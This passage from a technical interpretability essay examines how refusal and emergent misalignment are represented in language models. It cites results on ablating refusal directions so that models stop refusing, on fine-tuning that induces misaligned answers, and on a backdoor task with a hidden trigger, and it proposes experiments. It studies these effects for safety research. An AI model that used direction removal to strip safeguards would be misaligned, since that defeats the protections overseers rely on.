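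Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including hate speech, requests with missing information and tasks a model cannot do. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusals. This similarity is partly a ceiling effect, because at the reported strengths most directions made the models refuse almost every prompt, harmful or harmless.

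Removing directions gave a clearer difference. The table shows the share of previously refused prompts that the models no longer refused. The mixed direction comes from prompts of all 11 kinds.

| Model | Best direction from one kind | Mixed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.1% | 81.1% |

Geometry helps explain the mixed direction's advantage. If 11 unit vectors have pairwise cosines of 0.5, removing one vector's direction takes away only 25% of the squared length of each of the others. Their average has a cosine of about 0.74 with every one of them, so removing its direction takes away 55% from each. Removing the average direction can therefore weaken all 11 kinds of refusal even though the model represents them differently.

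However, the results for the general safety direction are hard to reconcile. Removing it affected only 1.8% of the refused prompts in Gemma, but the text reports that removing such a direction made safety refusals collapse, and most of the 11 kinds concern safety.

Joad and colleagues also broke the directions into sparse autoencoder features. They found a core set of features that many kinds of refusal share, and others specific to one or a few kinds. That suggests an answer between one mechanism and eleven. False refusals may be more varied still. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that capturing 80% of the variance in activations took substantially more principal components for harmless requests that were wrongly refused than for harmful requests that were refused. But variance can come from the topics of the prompts, so the number of components is not a count of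 mechanisms.

### Activation dimension is not update rank

Low-rank updates to many matrices can together change the activations along many directions, as the repair experiments on Llama suggested. Conversely, a rank-50 update to an up matrix can change the stream along only one direction if the down matrix maps all fifty changes to the same output direction. An update to a query matrix doesn't write to the stream directly. It changes which tokens the model attends to, so its effect on the activations depends on what those tokens contain.

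A real example of the mismatch is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) used full fine-tuning to train Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice, after which 21.4% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. When they truncated the weight update, the misaligned answers returned gradually as they kept more singular directions, up to 256 per matrix. Yet removing a single direction from the activations in a band of layers cut the rate to 9.8%, while removing a random direction did not reduce it. The behaviour therefore depended on many directions in the weights, even though about half of it depended on a single direction in the activations.

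*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports two interventions during training. Removing a small subspace from the activations of Qwen2.5-14B throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, though the model also failed to learn the narrow task. Blocking weight changes along the same subspace had no effect, with rates of 26.6% and 26.7%. The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments trained different sets of matrices. Still, a direction kept out of an update can still appear in the activations, because other weight changes can produce it indirectly.

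### The best case for a simple mechanism

Some adapters do little more than add a fixed vector. For example, the outputs of the rank-64 adapters in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* lay nearly along one line on most tasks. An adapter has no constant term, so it can add the same vector to every token only if all the inputs have a similar component along its read directions.

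The paper tested this account by replacing the adapter with a fixed vector extracted from its outputs. The vector reproduced much of the trained behaviour, though less reliably than the adapter. A vector trained from scratch worked at least as well as the adapter, except on a backdoor task, where both generalized poorly.

The backdoor task is the most relevant to refusal, because the model had to take risks when a trigger was present and avoid them otherwise. Always adding a vector at the last token produced this conditional behaviour almost perfectly on new examples of the training task. The vector contained no detector for the trigger, but it apparently changed what the last token attended to, so that existing attention heads detected the trigger. This supports the earlier suggestion that a refusal update could rely on detectors elsewhere in the model.

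Separate fine-tunes can also converge on a shared direction. Nadaf compared three adapters trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. After removing the generic similarity among the three, the similarity of their activation changes was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. If refusal training on fraud and on weapons converged in the same way, that would greatly strengthen the case for one mechanism.

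Neither study concerns refusal of harmful requests, and there is contrary evidence for each result. Retraining the fixed vector with new random seeds gave vectors with low cosine similarity to one another, so a mechanism can be simple without having a stable direction. Drake and Eberstadt compared misalignment directions from four kinds of training data and found cosines of only 0.03 to 0.27 after correcting for the uneven spread of activations. The correction lowered the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04, so apparent convergence can depend heavily on the measure.

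### The rank cap can select the mechanism

A low-rank update can reflect both a change to one mechanism and the training procedure, because an adapter's limited rank may lead the model to learn a simple mechanism that it would not otherwise learn. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on code with hidden security flaws, using the same data for every method. They measured misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, and the cosine similarity between the change in activations and an existing misalignment direction.

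| Training | Misaligned answers | Cosine with misalignment direction |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| Rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| Rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | −0.10 |

They suggest that a low-rank adapter cannot easily build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, as full fine-tuning can, so it strengthens a general tendency already in the model. Even the top singular direction of the full update moved the activations away from the misalignment direction, so the many small changes in that update were not obscuring a simple mechanism.

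The comparison between ranks used only one training run per rank, and the rank-1 model produced insecure code only 1.4% of the time, so it may have learned less of the task. The pattern also didn't appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models. But the contrast between rank-32 adapters and full fine-tuning held across several seeds. Similarly, a rank-1 adapter might strengthen an existing refusal direction while full fine-tuning builds something more specific, in which case studying the adapter would reveal little about the fully fine-tuned model.

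### Tests that would separate the two readings

Several experiments could show whether the low rank reflects one mechanism or the training procedure. Each should compare updates only between models that have matching refusal rates on harmful prompts and matching refusal rates on harmless ones.

| What to change | If one mechanism explains the rank | If the procedure explains the rank |
|---|---|---|
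| Optimizer | The leading components keep their function | The number of important components changes |
| Rank cap | Extra directions can go without affecting refusal | Refusal comes to depend on the extra directions |
| Random seed | Components respond to the same prompts in every run | Each run divides the work differently |
| Training data | One component handles kinds of harm absent from training | Components follow the topics or wording in the data |
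| Harmless fine-tuning as a control | Its leading directions don't affect refusal | Its spectrum and leading directions look much the same |
| Removal of equal energy | The leading direction matters far more than the rest | Equal energy has roughly equal effects |

Cosines alone are a poor measure for the first three rows. Qu and colleagues showed in a small example that two optimizers can learn the same input–output pair with read directions 37 degrees apart. Drake and Eberstadt found that even misalignment directions from runs differing only in their seed had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. Comparing which prompts activate a component and how removing it changes refusal is more informative.

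Experiments that change the training data also need harmless controls. If a model trained to refuse only fraud also refuses weapons requests, the adapter may have learned to detect harm in general, or it may rely on the model's existing detectors. The comparison with similar harmless questions proposed earlier would help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could also train one adapter on varied refusals and another on a single stock phrase to separate the effect of wording from that of harm.

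In the earlier update, with one singular value of 4 and fifteen of 1, the first direction has more energy than all the others combined, so deleting smaller directions can't remove as much energy as deleting the first. Shrinking the first direction instead of deleting it makes a match possible. Deleting all fifteen small directions removes 15 units of energy and leaves a single value of 4. Shrinking the first value from 4 to 1 also removes 15 units and leaves sixteen values of 1. Both edited updates have a norm of 4, so any difference in refusal must come from the directions that remain.

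The same comparison is possible for the harmful Llama updates in which the top two directions held 69% of the energy. Shrinking those two to 74% of their size would remove as much energy as deleting the other fourteen. If the top two directions cause the loss of refusal, shrinking them should restore more refusal than deleting the others.
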